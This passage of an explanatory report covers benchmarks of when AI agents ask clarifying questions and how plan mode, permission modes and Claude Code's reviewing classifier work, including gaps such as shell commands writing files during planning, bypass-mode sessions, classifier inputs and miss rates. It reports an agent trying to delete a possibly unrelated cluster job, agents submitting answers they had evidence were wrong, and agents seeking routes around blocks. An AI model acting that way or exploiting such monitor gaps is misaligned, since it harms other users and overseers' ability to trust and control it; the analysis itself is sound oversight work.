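Asking helped on average in all three, but rarely made up the whole loss. Nearly all the benefit came from the outcome-critical gaps. On MCP-Atlas tasks with these gaps, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 to 70 percent when it could ask. On tasks with benign gaps, GPT-5.2 dropped from 95 to 85 percent, although that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20.

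The number of questions a model asked did not reliably predict how much they helped. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73 percent and asked fewer each time, but both gained 32 points. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 still asked questions and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent of attempts and did not improve.

Vague wording lowered the pass rate more than missing information did. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on the office tasks, the pass rate was 30 percent when the pipeline deleted the information and 19 percent when it substituted a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that the agent tends to ask when information is obviously missing but guesses confidently when the wording is vague. Requests that refer to "the latest numbers" may cause the same problem.

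Agents also adjusted how often they asked questions when the prompt described how available the user was. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Its average progress on the tasks improved by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The executive might or might not have accepted the smaller improvement in exchange for fewer questions.

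These figures probably overstate how often agents ask in ordinary use. The standard prompt warned the agents that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, which few managers do when they make a request.

### Asking too much and asking too little

An agent could pass many of these tests by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that penalizes both needless questions and missed ones. Like LHAW, the benchmark comes from the data company Scale AI. It has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and human experts hid three to five gaps in each. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Other tasks contain contradictory instructions.

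The score, Ask-F1, uses precision and recall again, but now counts individual questions and gaps:

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}},\qquad \text{Recall}=\frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{all gaps}},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{Precision}\cdot\text{Recall}}{\text{Precision}+\text{Recall}}$$

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, its recall is 80 percent, but its precision is only 8 percent and its Ask-F1 is 14.5 percent. An agent that resolves one gap with a single question and misses the other four also scores badly.

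The results for database queries show both kinds of error. The pass rates again allow three attempts.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per task, although the tasks had four gaps on average. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and found far more of the gaps, but almost two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at asking questions, yet on the software tasks its recall fell to 35 percent and its precision to 26 percent. The newest models in the published results did somewhat better, with GPT-5.5 passing 29 percent of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passing 27 percent.

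Part of the drop from 91 to 39 percent reflects the test's design rather than poor judgment, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it finds each of four gaps 61 percent of the time, it finds all four in about 14 percent of attempts and succeeds at least once in three attempts on about 36 percent of tasks. This rough calculation treats the gaps and attempts as independent, but its result is close to the 39 percent that Opus 4.6 achieved. Recall is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how often an agent notices a problem.

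The agent didn't always ask a question when it noticed a problem. The researchers had a language model sort the failures. In 9 of 20 cases where Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong objective without being able to ask, it had evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. When it could ask, it still submitted such an answer in 8 of 20. A person who reads only the final answer wouldn't know that the agent had evidence against it.

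Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve the balance. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and added a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Both precision and recall improved on new tasks, and a model trained only on database queries also got better at asking in software tasks. Even without the final bonus, asking raises the model's expected reward whenever a question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant.

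That penalty is the same whether the agent is choosing the wording of a warning or deleting a customer's records. Ask-F1 has the same limitation, since it counts every gap equally. Every HiL-Bench task also contains gaps, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent would avoid asking needless questions when a request is clear. Matsnev's tests include complete requests, but when something is missing, they count any question as correct, even one about the wrong thing.

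### Simulated users answer at once and correctly

In all these agent benchmarks, a program or language model answers in place of a person and has access to the right answer. In HiL-Bench, this simulated user gives the stored answer if the question matches a gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". In LHAW, the simulated user has the original request. In Matsnev's tests, the agent receives the full request as soon as it asks for clarification, so it doesn't need to work out what to ask.

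These arrangements make results repeatable, but they make asking look better than it would be with real people. The manager might not know which database is the official one, or she might answer from her phone without reading the question carefully. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers. Pu and colleagues list the time an agent spends waiting as a drawback of asking, but don't include it in their results. Their prompt told the agent that the user was a busy executive, but the simulated user still replied as promptly as before.

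Simulated users can also be less helpful than real ones. A manager who is asked about the quarter might add that two of the department heads have changed jobs, which could matter more than the answer. The simulated users in LHAW and HiL-Bench are instructed to supply only what the agent asks for, so the tests may underestimate how much an agent can learn from a short conversation with a willing person.

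The chance of a wrong answer can make an otherwise useful question worthless. If the manager gives the wrong quarter one time in ten, an agent that is 70 percent sure which quarter she means can still cut its expected loss from 54 minutes to 18 by asking. If it is already 95 percent sure that she means the fiscal quarter, a reliable answer would save an expected 9 minutes, which justifies a 2-minute question. But with her error rate, a reply of "calendar" is about twice as likely to be a mistake as to be what she wants. Under the rule, the agent should then stick with the fiscal quarter whatever she says, so it gains nothing by asking. In practice, overriding her explicit reply would be hard to defend, and the agent would do better to spend another two minutes checking that she meant it.

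## Which answers are needed before work starts

The value-of-information rule compares asking with not asking at a single moment. In a long run, that comparison keeps changing because work based on a wrong assumption accumulates. To measure how quickly an answer loses its value, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at PwC gave agents the same missing information at different points in a run (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026). In their opening example, which resembles the revenue report, an agent spends 30 actions building the wrong table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

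### Supplying the answer partway through a run

The study used 84 incomplete requests from Pu and colleagues' LHAW benchmark, each missing a goal, constraint, input or piece of context. Each model first did every task three times from the complete request, to measure the average number of actions it took. The models then started from the incomplete request and received a message with the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number. If the revenue report normally takes 20 actions, the message would arrive at action 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18. It was worded like an afterthought from the user, such as a note that the result should be in CSV format.

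In one further condition, the agents had the complete request from the start, and in another they never got the missing information. They couldn't ask questions in any condition, so the experiment measures how much an answer helps, regardless of whether the agent notices that it needs one.

LHAW tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on all three of its benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 on one. Each condition had three attempts, for a total of over 6,000 runs. A task again counts as passed if one of the three attempts succeeded.

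### How finished work limits a late answer

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself, and they express this as a bound:

$$VOI_d(t)\;\le\;VOI_d(0)\,\big(1-C_d(t)\big)$$

$VOI_d(t)$ is the value of learning the missing information $d$ after $t$ actions, so $VOI_d(0)$ is its value at the start. The *commitment* $C_d(t)$ is the share of the first $t$ actions that depend on $d$.

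Suppose the agent spends its first four actions listing the databases, opening last quarter's report and finding the mailing list. These actions don't depend on which quarter the manager meant, so an answer after action 4 is as good as one at launch. Every later action does depend on it, so by action 10 six of the ten actions do and $C$ is 0.6. An answer that was worth 54 minutes at launch is then worth at most about 22.

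The researchers predicted that answers about goals and context would lose value fastest, because these affect nearly everything an agent does. Answers about inputs should lose value more slowly, since only some steps use the data and the agent can often find the source on its own. A constraint that arrives late might force the agent to rework finished parts, which could introduce new errors.

The bound rests on the assumptions that finished actions can't be undone and all matter equally, but neither fits the revenue report. Just before the email, 15 of 19 actions depend on the quarter, so under the bound the answer keeps about a fifth of its original value. If sending the wrong figures would waste 3,000 minutes, the answer was worth 900 minutes at the start and, under the bound, is now worth at most about 190. But the agent can still recalculate the figures before anyone sees them. An answer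 at this point would cut the expected loss from 900 minutes to 54, the average time needed to redo the work, so it is worth 846 minutes. Once the agent has emailed the wrong report to ten people, the answer is worth very little.

For an agent that changes things, the first action it can't undo therefore matters more than the number of actions it has taken. The experiment doesn't measure $C$, so it can show whether answers lose value in the predicted pattern but can't confirm the bound.

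### What late answers achieved

The table shows the share of cases passed, where each case is one model working on one task. The middle columns show when the missing information arrived.

| Benchmark and missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
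| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

The clearest result is for goals on MCP-Atlas, where providing the goal 10 percent of the way through the run was nearly as good as providing it at the start, but by 30 percent most of the benefit was gone. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and without further detail the models produced JSON. When the user's request for CSV came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

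In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues claim that information of any type does more harm than good if it arrives after the midpoint. Their figures for software repair contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at 90 percent of the run passed 71 percent of cases, versus 46 percent when they never learned it, and late constraints and inputs helped too. Some of that benefit may come from answers that weren't late, because a few software tasks took a single action with the complete request, and for those all five messages arrived at action 1. Even on MCP-Atlas the evidence for harm is weak, since the drop from 33 to 25 percent for inputs is about two cases out of 28.

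The contrast between goals and inputs is also weaker than they suggest. They conclude that input information stays useful through about half the run. But on MCP-Atlas, providing a missing input at 30 percent of the run recovered only 3 of the 24 points lost to the gap, while providing a missing goal then recovered 10 of 40. On SWE-Bench Pro, both still helped a lot at that point. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information. An agent repairing software can edit the file again, whereas MCP-Atlas tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so a wrong start uses up much of the run.

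Small samples make all of this uncertain. The MCP-Atlas result for goals rests on 18 cases, of which agents passed 14 when they received the goal 10 percent of the way through the run and 9 when they received it at 30 percent. The cases aren't independent, because several models attempted the same tasks. The case counts for SWE-Bench Pro also don't add up. With 18 tasks and three models there can be 54 cases, but the paper lists 88, perhaps because tasks with two gaps count twice. On TheAgentCompany, the office benchmark, agents failed most tasks even with the complete request, so timing could make little difference.

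After correcting for multiple comparisons, Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only for outcome-critical gaps in goals and constraints, meaning gaps that cause failure if nobody fills them. The latest point at which this benefit appeared was 30 percent. In the abstract, they present their findings as evidence against the idea that "earlier is always better", but in their discussion of these tests they conclude that earlier is always better and that there is no sharp cutoff.

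LHAW would class the manager's choice of quarter as a constraint, and only the SWE-Bench Pro results are informative about constraints. Success there fell from 81 percent with an early answer to 68 percent with a very late one, which was still better than with no answer. In one office task, however, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give figures in thousands. Some made rounding or formatting errors while rescaling finished work, and got lower partial scores than agents that were never told.

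### The work that a late answer wastes

An agent can pass a task and still waste much of its time. Gulati and colleagues estimated this waste by counting the actions an agent took before the message arrived that it did not take when given the complete request. On the office tasks, the wasted share of actions before the message rose from zero when it came 10 percent of the way through the run to 21.7 percent when it came at 90 percent. In a run of 40 actions, the agent would waste about eight of the first 36. Agents on the software tasks wasted an average of 0.7 actions with the earliest message and 10.4 with the latest.

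On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4 percent at the earliest point to 52.9 percent at the latest. The high starting figure means little, because an agent had taken only one or two actions by then. On the office tasks, the first actions are ones the agent has to take whatever the answer is, such as opening a browser.

These figures are upper limits, since some of the extra actions are useful. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may list the tables and look at their columns. A complete request would have made this unnecessary, but the agent may find the table without asking anyone.

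### When agents ask

In a separate test, three of the models could ask questions themselves. Each completed 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information, with a prompt warning that something critical might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the run, and Sonnet 50 percent.

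Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. They base the best time on pooled results from all three benchmarks, but these sessions were all on TheAgentCompany, where learning the goal early made no measurable difference, so it is unclear whether asking late hurt the agents' performance. They also call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is an odd label for a model that asked no questions in almost half of the sessions, even though every request was missing something.

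Newer models have replaced all of these, and more recent measurements suggest that agents now ask most of their questions early. In *OR-License*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, planning and scheduling problems from paid industrial projects and let them question a simulated client at any time. Each model asked between 86.7 and 98.3 percent of its questions before writing any code to solve the problem. The newer models may not be the only reason for the change, because this work is very different from the office tasks.

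The few later questions were often productive. Between 10.6 and 37 percent of questions asked before coding led to the confirmed solution of a specific problem, depending on the model. The figure was about 56 percent for questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked once it had a first candidate solution, and about 71 percent for those Hy4 Preview asked when it had a complete candidate that had not yet passed its own checks. This measure favors late questions, because an early question about the client's rules might prevent an error but wouldn't count as solving a problem.

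Other recent results show that current models rarely ask questions, and often ask about the wrong thing when they do. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds rephrased web tasks in their own words, sometimes leaving out requirements. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked questions in 23 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent, and the other seven models in 5 percent or fewer. Across the whole experiment, only 24 percent of the agents' questions concerned something the user had left out.

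The researchers then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the rephrased tasks, the average share of requirements it met went from 43.4 to 42.1 percent, so the rule didn't help. On tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, the rule lowered completion from 58.3 to 47.2 percent even when the agent had the original request, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't part of the task. Some of that drop may not be real failure, since the scoring used the original task and ignored the user's answers. Still, a product that always asks a question before starting work may gain nothing from it.

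Better questions would also solve only part of the problem. Li and colleagues looked at the runs that did worse with a rephrased request than with the original. In 59.9 percent of them, the agent acted on a requirement the user had mentioned but got it wrong. Only 17.1 percent lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned.

### Questions that belong at launch

The timing experiment most strongly supports asking early about the goal. *RealSWE* (2026), which evaluates coding agents on the sparse requests users actually write, offers more specific advice for software. Someone reporting a bug should describe the behavior they want, and someone requesting a feature should explain why they want it. If they don't, the agent should ask before it starts coding. The evaluation gave agents no chance to ask, so this recommendation is based on which missing facts hurt results most.

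*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested asking questions before coding. Models talked with simulated users about vague ideas for games, small apps and websites, then wrote a requirements document. The conversations improved both the document and the resulting software. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and produced little.

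Leaving requirements until later causes problems even when the user remains available. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated developer reveals requirements gradually and comments on the work, agents recovered most of what the developer wanted, but they forgot earlier requirements, introduced bugs and had trouble keeping the code correct as feedback accumulated.

Questions about inputs can often wait until the agent has checked what is available. An agent that lists the company's databases first may find the official revenue figures without asking, or at least narrow its question to the manager to two named databases. But the agent needs to know about any constraints on an irreversible action before taking it. If the manager wants to see the report before anyone else, the agent needs to know that before it sends the email, even though the instruction doesn't affect the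 first 19 actions.

### Needs that only the work reveals

Questions asked before a run starts can't uncover a requirement that the user doesn't know about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose payments keep timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries them. But the shop's logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. If the agent asked the owner what the module should do, a sincere answer could still lead to double charges.

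Liu and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions. In 56 percent of them, the user's first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project itself, which suggests that the rest had to come from the user.

They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from code, records or test runs. The simulated user's first request covered at most two of the five. When all five requirements were written down, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64 percent of the tasks, but from the partial request it completed 11 percent on its first submission. The user could then report problems with the result, such as a customer charged twice, and after four submissions the model had completed 30 percent. Agents often fixed the reported case without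 working out the rule behind it.

An agent can discover some of these requirements before it changes anything, if it reads enough. Liu and colleagues had three models write a plan and then carry it out. None completed more tasks on the first submission than it had without a plan, and Kimi K3's completion rate fell from 21.9 to 17.2 percent. The agents often stopped investigating too soon and planned around what they had found. Since no person reviewed the plans, the test doesn't show whether the shop's owner would have noticed that a plan left out the logs.

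Users can also change their minds once they see their idea taking shape. In the conversations Chen and colleagues studied, new requirements often emerged in later rounds because the simulated users had revised what they wanted. Answers to early questions about those requirements would have been out of date by the end.

The revenue report could raise such a question. Suppose the agent queries the billing database and finds large refunds dated one week after the quarter ended, all for sales made during the quarter. The manager should decide whether to subtract them, but neither she nor the agent knew about them at launch. She can make that decision only if the run pauses before the agent sends the email.

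## How a plan is written and what approving it permits

The manager could have learned about the refunds before the run if the agent had looked in the billing database first. Plan mode allows this because the agent investigates before it writes the plan.

The best-documented examples are two coding agents that run in a terminal, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced a successor to Gemini CLI called Antigravity CLI. Gemini CLI stopped serving free users and individual subscribers on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, but companies with a license and developers with paid API keys can still use it.

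### From request to draft plan

As of November 2026, Claude Code users enter plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab until the status bar shows it, or by typing "/plan" before a request, according to Anthropic. Both methods also work in Gemini CLI, where users can also just ask for a plan, according to Google's *Plan Mode*.

Some agents start planning on their own. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a coding agent that can enter plan mode without permission when a task looks ambiguous. CoCo, a coding and database agent from the data company Snowflake, first shows a dialog where the user can decline. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* lists ambiguous requirements and competing approaches among the reasons to plan, while CoCo starts work immediately on a task with clear, specific instructions. As with clarifying questions, this helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

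During planning, Gemini CLI's agent can read and search the project's files, search the web, and fetch a web page if the user confirms. It can also ask the user questions, such as which architectural option to choose or where a hidden configuration file is (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*).

Gemini CLI then asks for agreement twice. It discusses its findings and proposed strategy with the user and waits for informal agreement before drafting the formal plan. This can save the user from reading a detailed plan for an approach she would have rejected.

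The plan is usually a text file. Snowflake's typically has three to eight steps in order, along with the agent's findings, a way to verify the work, and the three to five most important files. Plans from Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, also list "non-goals", which Salesforce's *Plan Mode* defines as what the plan explicitly doesn't touch. In the revenue example, a non-goal could state the manager's assumption that the payroll database is off limits, so that the agent could see this limit and she could check it. But Salesforce doesn't describe any mechanism that would stop the agent from opening the database.

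### What the software blocks during planning

A product can keep an agent from changing things in two ways. The software that runs the agent can block certain tool calls, even if the model attempts them. Or the model's instructions can tell it not to make those calls, which works as long as the model complies. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, where the software enforces permission rules and instructions only affect what the model attempts.

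Gemini CLI mostly relies on enforcement. Its policy engine allows a short list of tools in plan mode, and the agent can write only Markdown files, and only in a folder for plans. The shell isn't on the list, so the agent can run commands only if the user adds a rule, such as one allowing "git status", which shows what has changed in a project. A rule that doesn't specify a mode also applies in plan mode. If a user has allowed a project's test command in all modes, the agent can run it while planning, and tests can change files.

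In Claude Code, plan mode is one of six permission modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly read |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the working folder and run common file commands there |
| Plan | Read, explore and write a plan |
| Auto | Most things, with a classifier reviewing the riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or already has it; the software refuses the rest |
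| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no review |

Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions started with bypass mode available, even if the user is not in that mode. In these sessions the model is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to edit a file or run a shell command, the action almost always goes ahead without a prompt.

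This may affect a fair number of people. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Not all of these would have run in a terminal or used plan mode, and the share may have dropped since. When a user does plan in such a session, "read-only" describes how the model should behave, but little prevents it from making changes.

The limits on what can run during planning are weaker for shell commands, even in ordinary sessions. By default, the reviewing classifier determines which commands can run. If the classifier is unavailable, or the user has turned it off for planning, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set.

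The classifier looks for dangerous actions, and many changes aren't dangerous. In auto mode, its default rules allow local file operations in the working folder and the installation of software that the project already lists as required. Anthropic doesn't describe a stricter standard for planning, so a command that creates a file could presumably pass, even though the software would block the same change if the agent used its editing tool. xAI acknowledges this gap in its own plan mode, which rejects edits made through editing tools but lets a shell command redirect its output to a file. The edit block also doesn't apply to helper agents that the main agent starts.

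Snowflake describes a tighter limit, under which its agent can run only read-only shell commands and database queries during planning. In the revenue task, the agent could still find the refunds in the billing data and include them in the plan, but it could not alter any records.

### Editing, approving and refusing

When the plan is ready, Claude Code offers three main choices. The user can approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it and check each edit by hand, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it, for instance to delete a step that emails a report.

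Gemini CLI offers similar choices and lets the user edit the plan or add comments to it. The agent revises its strategy in response to the comments and presents the new plan for approval. In xAI's agent, a user can comment on individual lines and approve the plan before the agent has addressed those comments. This saves a round of review, but the work starts before the user has seen how the agent interpreted the comments.

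A user can sometimes approve a plan with a single keystroke. In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but when the approval prompt is open, the same keys approve the plan. A user who wants to leave without approving has to press Escape first.

In all these products, approval also changes what the agent can do. Snowflake's "Build" button returns the agent to a mode with full access to files, commands and databases, and attaches the plan as context. Salesforce's "Approve Plan" button switches to a mode that carries out the work, and Unity's *Create and approve implementation plans with Plan mode* describes the same change for an assistant that helps build games. In xAI's agent, any automatic-approval setting the user had before takes effect again when planning ends.

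### Approval widens what the agent may do

In Claude Code's documented procedure, approving the plan lifts the restrictions of plan mode and moves the session to another permission mode, which then determines what the agent can do. The manager might think she has told the agent to do the five things in the plan and nothing else, but Anthropic describes no step in which the software compares an action with the plan or restricts the run to the actions listed there.

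If a developer approves a plan to change three files and chooses auto mode, the agent can still edit a fourth file in the same project without a prompt. The classifier won't check that edit either, because it skips edits in the working folder unless they touch protected files, such as the agent's own configuration. Anthropic justifies this by pointing out that users can review project edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier versions. That is reasonable for source code if somebody does review the edits, but it would not help the manager with an email.

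If the developer chooses to approve edits manually, she sees the proposed change to the fourth file and can object before it is made. But she has to compare the edit with the plan herself, so this is the older arrangement of approving actions one by one, with a plan written first.

If the session started with bypass permissions enabled, the first option approves the plan and switches to bypass mode with no further prompts. A user who chooses it because she likes the plan also permits nearly anything else the agent decides to do.

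In Gemini CLI, permissions can also spread from planning to the rest of the work. Lasting approval given to a tool in another mode doesn't apply to plan mode, but lasting approval given during planning applies to every mode, because Google treats it as a deliberate decision to trust the tool. Someone who approves a tool to help with research may not expect the agent to use it later, when it can change things.

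A plan can go ahead without anyone reading it. When a script runs Gemini CLI with no user present, the software approves the plan automatically and switches to what Google calls "YOLO mode", so the agent can carry out the steps without waiting for approval. Recent versions of Claude Code are more cautious. Unless the developer has chosen a mode, scripted runs start in Manual mode, and the software refuses any action that needs approval if nobody has arranged that approval.

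The plan is also a source of information for the agent, and some products rely on it heavily. With automatic model selection, Gemini CLI uses a stronger "Pro" model to write the plan and a faster "Flash" model to carry it out. An optional setting in Claude Code lets users clear the record of the planning phase when they approve the plan. If they do, the agent has to rely on the plan for whatever it needs from its earlier investigation, so a detail that seemed too obvious to write down could be lost.

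### What the reviewing classifier sees

Once the user has approved a plan and chosen auto mode, the classifier is the main check on the agent. Not every action reaches it. Anthropic describes the order roughly as follows:

1. The user's own permission rules come first, and can allow an action, refuse it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every shell command.
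2. Reading and editing files in the working folder go ahead, apart from the protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which mostly means shell commands and network operations.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again.

The classifier is a language model whose input is deliberately limited to the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except for read-only lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls.

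Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action allowed, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. Removing the results keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was also worse at catching agents that overstepped when it had this material. The drawback is that the classifier's input no longer shows where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent found in a list from one it made up.

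These inputs apply to checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of the request to the main model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the server check uses the same inputs.

The classifier looks for actions that go beyond the user's request, target systems it doesn't recognize, or seem to follow from hostile content. By default it blocks, among other things:

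- sending sensitive data outside the trusted environment
- releasing software to live systems
- deleting cloud storage in bulk
- destroying files that existed before the session
- force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository

The classifier should judge an action by its effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script, not just the harmless-looking command that starts it.

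These rules change, which changes what an approval permits. When Anthropic introduced the classifier, its examples of blocked actions included pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By November 2026, the default rules allowed pushes to any branch of the repository in use, including main, except branches that publish or deploy software. The same approved plan could therefore give the agent more freedom in the autumn than in the spring.

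At launch, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That sample is small, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules. But in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger and wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

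### Permission and prohibition in the user's own words

The classifier has to determine whether the user has agreed to an action, and Anthropic's rules make it hard to agree by accident. The rules have four levels. Hard blocks always apply, and the built-in one covers leaking data. Soft blocks cover other dangerous actions. Configured exceptions can override a soft block, and so can the user's explicit intent, if her message directly and specifically describes the action. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't permit a force push, although asking it to force-push a particular branch can.

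Approval normally covers one action. The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't clear the block, for example, because it leaves out the branch. A later force push needs fresh approval unless the user gave standing permission.

The rule may be so narrow because a broad permission would let the agent choose the target itself, and the harm often depends on the target. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. The user wanted a job cancelled but had never agreed to delete that one.

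Prohibitions are easier to express. If the user types "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks matching actions even where its default rules would allow them. The prohibition lasts until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. However, the software doesn't store the prohibition as a rule, so it can disappear if context compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

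It is less clear how an approved plan fits into this. Anthropic lists user messages, tool calls and project instructions as the classifier's inputs, but doesn't say whether they include the plan's text. The agent writes the plan, and the classifier doesn't receive the agent's ordinary prose. But Claude Code saves plans as files, so the classifier could receive the text through the tool call that writes the file. Even then, the words would be the agent's, and the user might have agreed to them only by pressing a key. Anthropic doesn't explain whether such approval counts as a message that specifically describes an action.

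If the classifier doesn't treat plan approval as consent, it may block a step that the user has read and accepted, such as a force push to a named branch, and the agent may look for a way around the block while the user is away. If it does, it could take a vague line such as "tidy up old branches" as consent to delete them. This kind of error was behind most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

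For the revenue report, the difference could affect what goes into the email. By default, the classifier blocks messages that contain sensitive details unless the user's "own message" authorized those details for that recipient. The manager's request mentioned a revenue report and the department heads, but not the table of the largest customers that the agent might add in its plan. Even if the manager approved that line of the plan, Anthropic's published rules don't make clear whether the classifier should let the email through.

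A user can reduce this uncertainty by typing the important permissions and prohibitions into the conversation, even if the plan already contains them. Standing instructions can go in CLAUDE.md, which both Claude and the classifier read.

### Automatic review as the default

Automatic review became the default for new sessions in August and September 2026. The change took effect for individual and team subscribers on 14 August, and Anthropic planned to extend it to Enterprise customers and cloud providers the following month. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or organization has chosen another mode or a special configuration applies. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on individual and team plans.

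Anthropic's main argument is approval fatigue. In one study, only 13.6 percent of paid testers refused a dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also wants agents to work longer without interruption. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

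A second comparison uses real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and they may prefer manual review when more is at stake. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, such harm would be more common in manual sessions even if both kinds of review were equally good.

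Both comparisons also concern harmful actions, but many misunderstandings don't involve any. Compiling revenue for the wrong quarter takes the same database queries as compiling it for the right one. If the report then goes to the people the manager named, the classifier is unlikely to block anything.

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". It recommends the mode for tasks where the user trusts the general direction, and advises people to review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Some customers have added their own restrictions. An engineering manager at Garner Health set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve emails or Slack messages, because he doesn't want Claude to contact people on his behalf.

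Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. If the manager approves the plan and chooses auto mode so that she can go to her meeting, the agent is less likely to ask about refunds it finds along the way. Claude still asks when the user's request explicitly relies on its asking. Before she leaves, she could type that the agent must show her the figures and wait for her reply before it sends anything. The classifier should then treat the email as blocked until she answers, but it might not if that instruction appeared only in the plan.

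## Whether people find the errors in a plan
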